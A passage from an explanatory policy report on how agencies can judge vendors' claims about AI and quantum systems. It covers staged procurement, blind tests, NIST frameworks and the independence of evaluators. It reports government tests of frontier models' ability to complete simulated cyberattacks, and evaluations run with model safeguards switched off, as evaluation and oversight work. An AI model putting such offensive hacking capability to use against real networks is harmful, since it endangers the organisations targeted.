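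The institute thus confirmed that hacking ability had jumped, but not that the model could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model, after Anthropic's, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

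Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide could still occur about one time in four. The later version also completed a second simulated attack, which is better evidence of improvement.

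### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

Companies also make extraordinary claims about quantum computing. Several say they can soon build a useful quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary computer impractically long. DARPA started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether any of them could do so by 2033. It counts a machine as useful if its results are worth more than the machine costs.

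In Stage A, which lasts six months and pays up to $1 million, a company describes the complete machine it intends to build. A team led by DARPA, with scientists from government and national laboratories, looks for reasons the machine would fail. Stage B lasts a year and pays up to $15 million. The team examines the company's research plan, its risks and the prototypes it would need along the way. In Stage C, worth up to $300 million, the team tests the company's hardware. The companies do not compete, so any number of them could pass, including all or none.

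About 18 companies entered Stage A in 2025. That November, DARPA named 11 for Stage B, including IBM, IonQ and Quantinuum, and their reviews were expected to finish around the end of 2026. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached the equivalent of the final stage through an earlier program. Passing a stage means the evaluators have not found a fatal flaw, which is weaker than showing that the machine will work.

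The stages keep early spending on unproven claims low. If every company received the maximum, the 18 first-stage awards and 11 second-stage awards would total $183 million, less than a single maximum award in Stage C.

An agency could copy much of this for AI. It could pay a vendor a small sum to specify what its system will do and how it could fail, then pay for a blind test, and commit large sums only after a trial with users. It could also reward its reviewers for finding flaws and judge every vendor against the same fixed threshold.

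The technical review is harder to copy. A physicist can use the error rate of a quantum computer's parts to estimate how many parts it needs, but nobody can calculate from a language model's design how well it will judge an intelligence report. However, an AI vendor usually has a product to test, while the quantum companies are still designing theirs, so a blind test can replace much of the review. A year-long stage would also outlast several AI models. Technical review is better suited to claims of provable safety, because the vendor submits a theorem with its assumptions, and specialists can look for an assumption that fails.

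### TEVV-Athlon

An agency that cannot find an existing evaluation of what it needs can build one. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft four-stage method for this in August. The method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) begins with the organization's objectives and leads to a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to what the organization wants to measure.

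For the triage system, the objective might be to warn officials sooner without missing more attacks. The events could be a blind test on old reports, a red-team exercise and a month of trial shifts. The tools could include system logs and a questionnaire for the analysts. One block might be the share of essential reports that reach an analyst, and another might be the time between a report's arrival and a warning. If the system does well in the blind test but the warnings come no sooner, the agency knows to look at how analysts use it.

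NIST's draft covers chatbots and agents, which the Pentagon's AI test manual does not. NIST asked procurement specialists, among others, for comments by October 6. The draft's method is voluntary and deliberately general, so an agency still has to set its own pass marks and write into the contract what happens when a system meets or misses them.

### Goodwill, money and politics

An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to test a closed model. For its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, which required the developers' help. A company that expects its model to do badly can decline or offer less access. An evaluator can test an open model without permission, which is one reason CAISI could test the Chinese ones so thoroughly.

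Governments can also withdraw evaluators' access to models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed its decision in October 2026. A British military buyer could therefore lose its best outside evaluator because of a dispute unrelated to the product.

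Developers sometimes control what evaluators may publish. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve the text. It said no other report on its website had required such approval. METR has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has taken free access and computing credits. Irregular sells its services to developers. A buyer should ask for the contract terms along with the results, though these arrangements do not show that any result is wrong.

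Government funding also puts pressure on evaluators. The package that funds the AI Security Institute includes up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new British biosecurity laboratory. A federally funded center may have no stake in the vendor's success but still depend on a military sponsor that wants to buy the product. The center is most independent when an office other than its sponsor commissions the test.

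CAISI's position has become less secure. The government hired and dismissed a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that they feared the center would soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the center more influence and money.

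In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular models, though it still publishes guidance. In late November, NIST requested comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much AI helps a person beyond what they could do without it. Guidance on testing methods is useful to a buyer with a laboratory, but one who must sign a contract next month needs the results. Nothing on the public record shows that officials altered a finding, but buyers cannot count on learning about an unfavorable one.

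The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would replace the voluntary agreements with a legal duty. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Evaluators on the premises could see failed tests and changes to a model that a company would not show a visitor. They could also come to share the company's point of view, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors at power plants may stay at one site.

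### Evaluating systems for secret missions

CAISI can test whether a model writes good code, but it does not know what an intelligence desk has missed in the past. The British institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. A model could do well on both organizations' tests and still overlook the planted story in the analyst test.

Government testers with clearances can fill part of this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under the order, officials are developing classified tests of hacking ability, and participating developers give the government early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10,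 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy makes the tests harder to train for, but it also stops outside statisticians from finding mistakes in them.

The NSA's director both sets the standard for these tests and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded centers such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory as assessors and leave the final decision to cleared agencies. These centers already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers for funding. The proposal concerns models' hacking ability, but the same centers could run the analyst test, with the agency's own analysts writing the cases.

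Another approach lets the agency and the vendor keep their secrets from each other. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analyzing data that its owner will not share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research should allow rigorous tests even when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. An agency might then test a vendor's model on secret reports without showing the vendor the reports or receiving a readable copy of the model. The agreement is for research, so a buyer should not assume that security officials will approve the method for top secret work.

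Shared test suites are a simpler way to divide the work. CAISI and the company Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it and that the best got roughly 67 percent right. Scale keeps the questions private, but Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. A buyer who relies on such a suite should therefore ask who can see the questions.

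An agency could have outside evaluators write the unclassified half of a test suite and cleared staff write a classified half in the same format, then run several models on both. If the models rank in the same order on both halves, the agency has more reason to use the outsiders' results to predict performance on classified work. If the order changes, it cannot rely on those results for that purpose.

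### Small staffs and aging results

If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overhead, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The computing for a single test can be cheap. The British institute paid about $85 for each run of its long simulated attack with Opus 4.6, or about $850 for ten. Most of the effort goes into writing tests that models have not seen, checking them, and reading the logs. An agency that wants help with its own purchase should therefore offer staff and test cases as well as money.

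Test results can become outdated before a contract ends. In 2025 METR reported a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent. By early 2026 METR thought that newer tools were probably speeding programmers up, but it could not measure the gain reliably, partly because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. An agency that plans to compare analysts with and without a system may have the same problem, so it should measure how the analysts work before they get used to the system.

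Evaluators can keep up with new models by rerunning a fixed set of tests. CAISI already had most of the tests it used for GLM-5.2, so it could assess the model within about a month of its release. The British institute used only 70 of its 96 short tasks in its comparison so that it could include older models. But fixed tests eventually become too easy, as the competition mathematics did, and evaluators have to write harder ones.

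An outside evaluator's result can save the buyer work even if it covers only part of the claim. If a claim has a 5 percent chance of being true, passing the earlier blind test, which true claims pass 90 percent of the time and false ones 10 percent, would raise that to 32 percent. If an outside evaluator had already obtained a result that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, that result would raise the probability from 5 to about 21 percent, and passing the agency's own test would then raise it to about 70 percent. As with repeated blind tests, the 70 percent figure holds only if the two results are independent.
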